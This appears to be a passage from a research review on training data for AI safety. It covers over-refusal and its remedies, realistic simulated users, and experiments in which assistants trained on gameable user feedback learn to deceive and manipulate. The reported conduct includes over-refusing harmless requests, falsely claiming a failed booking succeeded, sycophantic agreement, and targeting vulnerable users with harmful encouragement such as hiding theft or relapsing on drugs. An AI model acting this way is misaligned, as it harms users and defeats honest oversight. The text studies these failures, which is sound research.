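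Harmless adversarial requests also seem to have improved safety. Adding them to the harmful adversarial ones cut the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0% and of plain attacks from 32.1% to 20.8%, though the rate for the researchers' own new jailbreaks rose slightly, from 1.0% to 2.5%. Perhaps the model had to learn more about the content of requests because it could no longer refuse based on a jailbreak's style. The larger amount of data could also explain part of the gain.

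These results also show that the share of refusals in the data does not by itself determine over-refusal. Refusals make up a fifth of the full training mix, compared with at most 9% in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, yet the refusal rate on XSTest stayed within half a point of the rate with no safety data. Plain harmful requests alone raised that rate by only two points. The two studies also differ in the amount of general data, the wording of the refusals and the version of XSTest, so it isn't clear which difference prevented the heavy over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw.

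### Harmless requests built from harmful ones

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ask how closely the harmless requests must resemble the harmful ones. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful request once the signs of harmful intent are removed. For instance, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the harmless action of making a video and the ordinary phrase "Can you help me". Training a model to refuse this request links both the action and the phrase to refusal.

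To extract the triggers, GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful request, then rewrites the request to keep these events and remove the harm. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents becomes one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". The researchers then give the new request to GPT-4o and repeat the extraction if the model does not answer helpfully.

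To test whether the triggers cause refusals, they also had GPT-4o write versions increasingly unlike the originals. Level 1 paraphrases the trigger, level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop several, leaving only a general question about obtaining documents safely from an office. They tested a version of Llama 3 altered to refuse very little, which refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of the triggers and 96.4% of the level 3 versions. When harmless training data carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it refused 71.4% of the triggers but only 45.4% of the level 3 versions. The model refused less often as requests became less like the harmful ones in training.

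The remedy is to train on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary dialogues from Alpaca, using the same harmful requests and refusals in both cases. The table gives results for the Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 Alpaca dialogues | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
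| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard over-refusal prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School math problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched requests did far better with about a ninetieth of the harmless data. But the comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of generic data, because a model that refuses nearly every school math problem after training on 22,000 ordinary answers has been pushed unusually hard toward refusal. Bianchi and colleagues saw no such collapse with a similar mix, and when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, the model trained with Alpaca refused no math problems. That model still refused 98.5% of the hard prompts, compared with 57.1% for the model trained with matched requests, so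 the advantage of matched requests is more reliable on borderline requests than on math.

Over-refusal remained higher than before safety training in 16 of 20 comparisons across models, training methods and tests, although the paper describes it as falling below its original level. Models trained with the matched requests also answered more harmful requests. In the reinforcement learning experiment, the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered was 25.3% with the matched requests, compared with 8.2% with Alpaca.

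Another comparison varied how closely the harmless training data matched the triggers. Training on level 2 versions instead of the original triggers raised refusals of general requests from 21.1% to 54.6%, nearly as high as with Alpaca, while the share of harmful requests answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. The increase in refusals is surprisingly large, given that level 2 versions drop at most one element. Refusals spread easily from harmful requests to looser versions of the triggers, but training on answers to those looser versions did little to reduce refusals.

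Lu and colleagues found smaller benefits from adding harmless requests that look alarming but are not built from the harmful ones in training. They added XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, with answers, to a training set of 20,000 Alpaca dialogues and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. On OR-Bench, compliance rose from 34% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B, did not change for Llama 3 8B and fell slightly for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Even on XSTest, where the test prompts had been in the training data, compliance reached only 74% to 84%. The added prompts were about 1% of the dialogues, which may partly explain their limited effect.

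Their method adds a stage before safety training that uses the prompts with almost no replies. It trains the model's middle layers to represent harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones differently, which reduces K between them. The later safety training uses the same requests and replies as before. Qwen2.5-7B then complied with 71% of OR-Bench requests instead of 34%, and safely handled 94% of harmful requests instead of 95%. For Llama 3 8B, compliance rose from 59% to 85%, but its general abilities declined a little. This is good evidence that the user's side matters, because the model learned something different from the same refusals once it could distinguish the requests.

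### Refusals from five areas of danger

Training on a narrow range of harmful requests can cause the opposite problem, in which the model fails to refuse requests outside that range. For *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) collected 8,019 requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence. They matched each request to one of only 14 supportive refusals they had written, which acknowledge the person, suggest a calming or self-help step and refer them to professional help. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 27B on 7,019 of these pairs, with reasoning that another model added.

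The fine-tuned model refused almost all new requests from the same five areas. But it refused 17.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which closely resemble the benchmark's safe ones, compared with 59.0% for the original model. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer of the safe prompts, 3.6% compared with 13.2%. The researchers conclude that it had learned to refuse within its training areas but treated many of the XSTest prompts as outside them.

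Missing topics can't be the whole explanation. SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories of risk, far more than the five in training, yet the fine-tuned model complied with virtually none of its harmful requests, compared with 17.1% for the original model. The two tests are harder to compare because different judge models scored them. Their requests also differ in form, which could matter here too, since training on questions gives incomplete protection against instructions.

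The training replies also affected the fine-tuned model, which sometimes treated factual or harmless messages as a crisis, or mistook a victim or witness for someone planning harm. The training data paired thousands of requests with only 14 replies, so it did little to teach the model to respond to the details of each situation. The model's replies were more relevant when the researchers instead described the same approach in a system prompt, without fine-tuning. With this prompt, the original model refused 78.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but over-refusal also rose, to 24.0%.

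### Changing the refusal instead of the request

Much of the over-refusal that Kim and Kim traced to the stock refusal sentence comes from its position. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the sentence opened each training refusal, 58% when it came in the middle of the explanation and 60% when it came at the end. Using 15 different wordings instead of the single stock sentence, still at the beginning, raised compliance to 55%. Removing the sentence helped more than any of these changes.

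These results fit the view that a fixed refusal sentence makes refusal easy to predict from a few words in the request, and so seems to let the model learn less about the request than an explanation requires. The researchers examined which parts of 79 harmless XSTest prompts most influenced the start of the model's reply. When training included the fixed sentence, the most influential parts were meaningful parts of the request in only 7 cases and isolated risky words in 48. After training on explanations alone, they were meaningful in 78 cases.

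Removing the sentence had little effect on safety. Averaged over four tests that include jailbreaks, the model complied with 20% of harmful requests after training on explanations alone and 21% with the stock sentence. The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning, when the researchers only placed example dialogues in the prompt. Compliance on XSTest was then 81% with explanations alone and 52% when the examples also contained the stock sentence.

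OpenAI changed both the replies and the grader. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its response depend too much on how the user words the request. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered the one phrased as an engineering calculation and refused the one that began by asking how to light the material from a distance.

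Their alternative, safe-completion training, bases the reward on what the assistant's reply contains:

r = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the rules to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and a reply can earn it by doing the task or offering useful, safe alternatives. Suppose a full but dangerous answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe overview with suggestions has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give direct answers, limited answers without operational detail, and refusals that offer alternatives.

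Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training. Both versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

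Most of that gain came from better replies to malicious requests, and the new method's effect on over-refusal appears to have been smaller. In the automated scoring, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, so a refusal with useful alternatives scores higher even when both models were right to refuse. Some over-refusal may be counted in the malicious group, because the classifier tended to label ambiguous requests as malicious.

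### How much each side explains

Several of these studies used XSTest's harmless prompts, so their results can be compared, but only roughly, because the studies started from very different refusal rates and detected refusals in different ways. In Kim and Kim's experiments, replacing a stock refusal and explanation with an explanation that names the requested action cut refusals and partial refusals by about two thirds in both Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral model. Adding harmless requests to the training data had a smaller effect, cutting refusals by 38% in the comparison of plain requests in *WildTeaming at Scale* and by 7% to 24% in the three models that Lu and colleagues trained with extra prompts. For plain requests that contain alarming words, the wording of the refusals in the training data therefore seems to explain more of the unnecessary refusals than a lack of similar harmless requests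 does.

The user's side matters more when harmless requests are written in the same style as attacks. Adding harmless adversarial requests removed about 95% of refusals of such requests, although Kim and Kim did not test whether better refusals would have the same effect.

The two shares need not add up to 100%, because both remedies may correct the same errors. In Kim and Kim's keyword experiment, leaving out the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless requests about shooting, but adding training data with harmless questions about shooting photographs might have done the same. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train models on stock and specific refusals, each with and without matched harmless requests. If both changes together worked little better than either alone, over-refusal could not be attributed to just one side, and developers could choose whichever remedy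 reduces safety less.

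## Experiments that change how realistic the simulated user is

The requests in safety mixes like these are stored text. When a simulated user writes the messages, the developer chooses the model that plays the user, and that model's tendencies determine how often users are vague, stubborn or easily satisfied. Most researchers prompt an assistant model to play this role. Several experiments from 2026 test whether training with simulated users that behave more like people produces a better assistant.

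### How role-played users differ from people

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes realism at three levels: what users do in a conversation, what they bring to it (such as emotions and knowledge), and how they write. Role-played users differ from people at all three.

Simulated users tell the assistant too much too early. Gul, Laban and colleagues found in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (2026) that users in real WildChat conversations state 56% of their requirements in the first message on average, whereas two role-playing models stated 70% to 77%. Simulated users also stay interested for too long. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), simulated customers do not lose interest in the cases where the real customers did.

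Using a different assistant model to simulate the user may add little variety. Wu and Khatua, in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, compared human and model replies to a Reddit post about politics and social media. The model agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time, while some people mocked the post or analyzed how Reddit was becoming political. GPT-4o-mini's replies to Reddit posts were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own writing, and many human replies were far less predictable.

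Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on 343,951 WildChat conversations to write the user's turns more realistically. The model receives a summary of the user's goal that leaves out the details, because a model given every detail can simply repeat them. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from an assistant model.

The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o playing a user. The figures for people come from PRISM, a separate collection of chatbot conversations.

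| Measure | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Word overlap with the goal summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Average score for human authorship from an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | 38.9% | 94.0% | no figure |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0% | 94.7% | no figure |

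In the role test, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant admits uncertainty and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually dropped its role and tried to answer. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had. Larger assistant models were not consistently better at playing users, but the larger of two UserLM models was better on all six measures.

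The difference between simulated and real users that matters most for honesty may be when they object. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* examines real conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged something the user believed. People pushed back 23.8% of the time when a judge model considered the challenge wrong and 19.3% when it considered it right. The main GPT-based simulator pushed back 48.8% and 21.1% of the time, respectively. An objection from the simulator therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant was wrong by 2.3, while an objection from a person multiplies them by only about 1.2.

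The simulator also sometimes argued against the claim it was supposed to believe. It did this in 10 of 20 conversations in which it objected after the assistant had agreed with it, while none of the real users did. Showing it examples of real users' reactions did not make its objections depend more on whether the assistant had disagreed. Two Claude models responded to disagreement much as people do, but they pushed back far more often overall.

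### Task success with realistic users

Naous and colleagues also tested whether the simulator changes how well an assistant seems to perform. GPT-4o attempted 65 math and programming tasks, ten times each, with a simulated user who revealed the problem gradually during the conversation. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Part of this drop may come from faults in the simulator. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and an assistant cannot solve a problem if the user omits a necessary number. UserLM-8b also added demands much more often, such as forbidding Python's built-in min and max functions. Real users also omit information and add demands, but the experiment did not measure how often because it included no human users.

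*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent uses tools to help customers. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people. Its success rate was 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading assistant models played the customer, and about 48% with two Qwen models that had only pretraining. With simulators trained to imitate users, the rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. Assistant models playing the customer make the task too easy, but a simulator that lowers an assistant's score isn't necessarily more realistic.

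### Training four assistants with four simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested whether these differences affect what an assistant learns. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three role-played a user. The first worked from a plain prompt, the second from a real opening message, and the third from a real opening message and a persona. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the user turns of about 269,000 WildChat conversations, and it also continued from real opening messages.

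The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant talked to two assistants side by side for at least five exchanges and chose the better reply each time. People preferred the assistant trained with plain role-play to the untrained one 50.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which was no detectable improvement. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and to the role-play version 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%).

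These margins are modest, but the true differences may be larger. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had preferred, so a poor reply was unlikely to harm the rest of the conversation.

The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real WildChat users, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements. Three judge models not used in training checked the replies. Each percentage in the first four rows is how often the assistant in the column heading beat the one in the row heading, with a margin of error just under 3 points.

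| Opponent | Plain role-play | Real opening | Persona | Fine-tuned user model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained assistant | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.3% | 68.4% |
| Plain role-play | | 55.2% | 56.6% | 63.9% |
| Real opening | | | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Persona | | | | 58.5% |
| Checklist items satisfied (untrained: 51.1%) | 53.6% | 56.6% | 57.7% | 61.5% |

The human study compared the fine-tuned user model only with plain role-play, which also lacks real opening messages. Its result therefore combines the effects of real openings and fine-tuned follow-ups, which were tested separately on WildBench. There, real openings with role-played follow-ups had a 55.2% win rate over plain role-play. Replacing those follow-ups with fine-tuned ones gave a 60.0% win rate over the version with only real openings, so the later user turns matter too. Personas gave no detectable benefit over real openings. WildBench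 probably favors the fine-tuned user model somewhat, because both come from WildChat, but the human study doesn't have this bias.

A more capable role-playing model did not help significantly. When newer Qwen3 models played the persona users, the trained assistant beat the untrained one 60.0% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter user model and 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With fine-tuned user models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0%, and the largest model was clearly better than the other two. Larger user models also predicted real users' messages more accurately. These results support the view that the assistant benefits from user models that resemble people, since a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently but isn't necessarily more like a real user.

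### Does the training carry over to other users?

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a new user model, fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a later period with different assistants. The judges used in training scored the conversations, this time from 0 to 100.

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real opening | Trained with persona | Trained with fine-tuned user model |
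|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned user model | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model had the highest score in every row, even with role-played users it had never encountered. The assistant trained with plain role-play nearly matched it when tested with plain role-play, but was almost 10 points behind with either fine-tuned model. Testing each assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with would have missed this weakness.

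Even the scores with fine-tuned users predict human preference poorly. Training with plain role-play raised the assistant's scores from the judges by 12 points when a fine-tuned model played the user, but participants in the writing study showed no preference for the trained assistant. The tasks differed, but the judges may also reward qualities that people don't value.

When the fine-tuned model played the user, the advantage of the assistant trained with it over the one trained from real openings grew as conversations got longer. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a limit on how much such errors can accumulate. Let J be the expected total reward over H turns, R the largest possible reward per turn, and δ_i the average difference between the real and the simulated user's probabilities for what comes next at turn i. Then

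|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · Σ (H − i) · δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1

An early error counts more because it changes the rest of the conversation. If δ_i is 0.1 at every turn, the gap is at most 1.5R in a five-turn conversation (30% of the largest possible total reward) and 5.5R in a ten-turn one (55%). Real gaps may be much smaller than these upper bounds, but the bounds show why long conversations need a more accurate simulator.

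### Which skills improved

The gains in Suh and colleagues' experiment were largely in open-ended work. Compared with plain role-play, training with the fine-tuned user model raised the share of WildBench requirements satisfied by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. Math and coding showed no significant difference, presumably because success there depends more on the assistant's ability to find the right answer.

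The researchers also grouped the checklist requirements by theme. Training with the fine-tuned user model improved the assistant most in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specificity and detail, and clarity, compared with the untrained assistant. It did not significantly change numerical accuracy, code correctness or adherence to length and format. Training with role-played users significantly improved only clarity.

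The neutrality result is the one most closely related to the assistant's values. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that models trained directly on WildChat pick up neutral stances from GPT-3.5's replies. That can't explain the result here, because the assistant never trained on those replies and the user model learned to write only the user's side. Perhaps realistic users brought up sensitive subjects more often, which gave the judges more chances to reward a balanced reply. In that case the change would depend on both the user and the grader. A checklist item about neutrality is also weak evidence of whether the assistant refuses a dangerous request or stands by an unwelcome fact.

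It is also unclear whether assistants need realistic users or just more varied and difficult ones. The fine-tuned user model withholds information and phrases things ambiguously, so it is more varied and difficult than the role-playing model as well as more realistic. A useful control would be a simulator that is equally varied and difficult but doesn't behave like real users. The persona condition partly tests this, but the personas may not have changed the role-playing model's behavior much.

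### More realistic simulators

Three projects have since tried to improve on ordinary fine-tuning. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulator privately evaluates each reply before writing its next message. It writes a short thought, rates the reply from 1 to 5, and records whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred 238,636 of these evaluations from WildChat to use as training data. It classified 14% of the reactions as criticism and only 1% as praise, so a simulated user who regularly thanks the assistant is unusual.

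The private evaluations improved the simulators' style more than their behavior. On a scale where 1 means the text matches human writing on ten statistical measures, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.51 when role-playing, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.86 after training with the evaluations. At 27 billion parameters, however, the evaluations brought no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. They also made the simulators slightly less likely to criticize replies that real users had criticized, which could be a drawback when training an assistant to handle disagreement.

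Phan and colleagues explicitly trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to be difficult. They started with ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. GPT-5.6 labeled uncooperative behavior in these conversations and merged the labels into 13 categories, which fall into five rough groups.

| Kind of difficulty | Behaviors |
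|---|---|
| Missing information | Judging by unstated criteria; not answering clarifying questions; leaving something out and then blaming the assistant |
| Changes of direction | Shifting the goalposts; switching to another goal; contradicting an earlier statement; abandoning an unfinished request |
| Excessive demands | Adding constraints that rule out the proposed solution; packing too much into one request; insisting on something impossible |
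| Pressure | Impatience without useful feedback; belittling or entitled language |
| False information | Presenting a false premise as fact |

Unstated criteria were the most common, at 40.7% of the labeled behaviors, followed by shifting goalposts at 13.4%. The researchers had the simulator practice each behavior in customer-service scenarios, with no special behavior in a third of the examples. A judge scored how clearly the behavior appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable point (p), how natural it was (n) and whether it fit the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

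r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

and the researchers halved it if the simulator merely described the behavior. The resulting 9-billion-parameter model scored 94.0 on RealUserSim, which compares simulated with human conversations, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. Its narrower lead on another benchmark, SOUL (65.7 against 64.9), is less informative because the researchers had also trained it on SOUL's tasks.

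Gul and colleagues address a weakness of fine-tuned user models, which sound natural but often wander off or stop before they have said what they want. Their model, UserLM-2.0, begins with ordinary fine-tuning on WildChat and then trains with the reward

r = q · (c + n + t)

Here q is 1 if the conversation avoids basic errors such as copying out the goal, and 0 otherwise. The coverage score c is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator conveys. The naturalness score n is 1 if a small classifier labels the user as a real person, and 0 otherwise. The term t is a small bonus for stopping at the right time or a penalty for stopping too soon. The researchers retrain the classifier every 25 steps because the simulator otherwise learns a narrow style that the classifier wrongly labels as human. With regular retraining, 71.8% of conversations passed the final naturalness test, compared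 with 42.0% when the reward ignored naturalness and 11.3% when the classifier was trained only once.

In the UserLM-2.0 evaluation, a conversation is valid if the user conveys at least 80% of the requirements, avoids basic errors, ends the conversation and fools at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned user model from the experiment by Suh and colleagues and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid.

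Nobody appears to have trained an assistant with UserLM-2.0 yet, so its practical value is unknown. A simulator evidently doesn't need to pass as human throughout a conversation to be useful in training, since the fine-tuned model used by Suh and colleagues produced a better assistant even though about six in seven of its conversations fail this test.

### Effects on the trained assistant

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also reports results for trained assistants, but the choice of simulator had a smaller effect than in the experiment by Suh and colleagues. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench requirements before training. After training with rewards from the same external judge, it satisfied 39.8% with a role-played user, 40.6% with an ordinary fine-tuned user, and 41.1% with a fine-tuned user that also wrote private evaluations.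 Using the most realistic simulator instead of role-play added only 1.3 points to a gain of 11. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, replacing role-play from real openings with the fine-tuned user model added 4.9 points to a gain of 5.5.

The two studies used different assistants, simulators and ways of giving rewards, so it isn't clear why the effects differ so much. The smaller effect is also uncertain, because each average comes from three rounds of replies by a single trained assistant. Those rounds don't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

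In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, training with a role-played user made the assistant worse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma assistant to edit documents and tutor students in math, with a reward that compared its final output with a known target. The editing score, which measures overlap with the wording of the target document, fell from 32.2 to 26.1 after training with a role-played user but rose to 34.6 with a fine-tuned user. In math, both simulators helped, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3% with the role-played user and 91.5% with the fine-tuned one. The researchers attribute the role-played user's weaker results to its accepting flawed work or giving away the answer.

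No judge model influenced the reward, so this is good evidence that the simulated user alone can matter. It is weaker evidence that human data helps than the paper suggests, because the simulator learned from dialogues in which a much larger Qwen model played the user. The benefit therefore came from training a user suited to the task rather than from real people's messages.

Phan and colleagues trained an agent in several interactive environments and tested it in eight, including three it had not trained in. Nine models that had not played the user in training did so in the tests. The agent's average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS, which led to higher scores with each of the nine test users. Adding feedback based on the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. This last gain comes from the extra training signal,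 because the simulated user stayed the same.

The consistency across the nine test users is encouraging, but all of them were models. The results don't show what the 13 behaviors contributed, because MIMESIS also differs from GPT-5.5 in size, training data and reasoning method. To isolate the behaviors' effect, the researchers would have to train agents with versions of MIMESIS that used them at different rates.

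### Refusal and honesty

All these training experiments measure helpfulness, collaboration or task success. No published experiment seems to vary the simulated user's realism or the mix of personas and then measure refusal or honesty. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* cites a study by Abdulhai and colleagues that used multi-turn reinforcement learning to reduce deception, but it did this by having a judge score each turn, so its method concerns the grader rather than the simulated user.

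The data behind these simulators make the omission more serious. Suh and colleagues, Gul and colleagues and the intrinsic-feedback project all used versions of WildChat without the toxic conversations. Suh and colleagues also removed conversations that opened with frequently copied text, which would exclude widely shared jailbreaks. The fine-tuned users are therefore realistic mainly for ordinary requests and probably give the assistant little practice at refusing. An assistant might keep refusing as it did before this training, or refuse less as it learns to satisfy users, and no one could tell which from a WildBench score.

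MIMESIS comes closer to simulating the users needed to study an assistant's values. A user who insists on a false premise tests the assistant's honesty, and one who keeps demanding something company policy forbids tests whether it keeps refusing. But the published scores combine all the tasks, so they don't show how the assistant treated these users. An assistant could raise its score by asking better questions without becoming more willing to correct a false claim.

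The choice of simulator may matter less when measuring sycophancy than when training against it. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, tested three assistants with different simulated users. Each assistant's sycophancy rate varied by 4 to 7 points across these users, which is within the noise for 100 conversations. Almost any user who applies pressure can reveal a trained assistant's tendency to give in, but during training the simulator also affects how often giving in is the right response.

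Suh and colleagues released their trained assistants, so researchers could already get a first answer by giving each one harmful requests, harmless requests that look alarming, and objections to right and wrong answers. Any consistent difference between the assistants would come from the simulated users.

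## Experiments with simulated users who reward bad answers

In most of the experiments on realistic users, a separate judge did the scoring. A developer can also let users set the reward, for instance by training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a chat product. Such feedback is free and plentiful, but people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them. A gameable user is one the assistant can get to rate such replies highly. When a model plays this user in training, the assistant learns from the simulated user's ratings as well as its words.

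### Four ways to earn a good rating

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Later work builds on this study.

| Setting | Situation | Why a bad reply can earn a high rating | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as gambling, theft or drugs | The user wants permission | To encourage the behavior, sometimes with practical advice |
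| Booking assistance | The assistant's booking tool returns an error | The user cannot see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Users who try it have a good experience and rate later replies higher | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | A user asks about a contested topic and reveals a political side | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

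To simulate feedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct read each conversation and rated the reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. GPT-4o-mini did this in the action-advice setting, where Llama was too unrealistic. The researchers averaged over the probabilities that the model gave to the ten possible ratings:

r = Σ k · P(k), for k from 1 to 10

A model that puts equal probability on 8 and 9 gives a rating of 8.5. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that needs only single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs of replies. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

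The assistant started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model that behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. When every user was gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few training rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medication taken from work. The trained assistant calls this a temporary loan and explains how to do it unnoticed. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful.

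In the experiments on therapy talk and political questions, the conversation ends after one assistant reply, so the simulated user writes nothing after the opening message and influences training only through the rating.

### Singling out 2% of users

Many people would object to a therapist who approved of theft, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of simulated user in the therapy setting. Gameable users rewarded harmful encouragement, while independent users gave it low ratings. The assistant had notes implying either that a user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, or that the user was independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

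A short calculation shows why so small a group can matter. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything in the prompt. Suppose harmful advice gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. It raises the expected rating when

p · g > (1 − p) · l

With illustrative values of g = 4 and l = 6, harmful advice raises the expected rating only if p exceeds 60%. If 2% of users are gameable and the assistant can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone would lower its ratings sharply. But suppose the notes on every gameable user contain some cue that also appears in 1% of the other notes. Then p is 67% when the cue is present and zero when it is absent, so the assistant gets the highest ratings by harming only the users with the cue.

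In *On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*, the share of gameable users mattered less than how well the cue separated them from other users. In a post about the study, the researchers report that changing this share made almost no difference in harm to gameable users. They suggest that the absolute number of gameable users in training may matter more than the proportion.

Williams and colleagues tested a model trained with 10% gameable users on two conversations that differed only in the character traits in the notes. In both, a restaurant owner who has gone three days without methamphetamine is exhausted at work and asks whether to take a small amount. When the notes described a man who depended on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take the drug. When they described someone open to other ways of managing stress, it warned him about relapse. The researchers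 chose this example by hand.

### Safety data and filters

Adding ordinary safety data to the training only slightly reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues mixed in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which made up 75% of the training examples in some runs, and separately tried another safety dataset.

The reason may be a gap in the user turns, as in the rude-and-harmful example. These datasets presumably contain few notes describing a gullible patient, so their good replies don't contradict a rule of encouraging such patients. The experiment did not include the obvious remedy of adding good replies to users with the same notes.

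The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still became harmful after training on the milder ones that remained. The researchers suspect that it extrapolated from them. If slightly permissive replies are consistently rewarded more than slightly cautious ones, training pushes the assistant toward permissiveness even when no single example is alarming.

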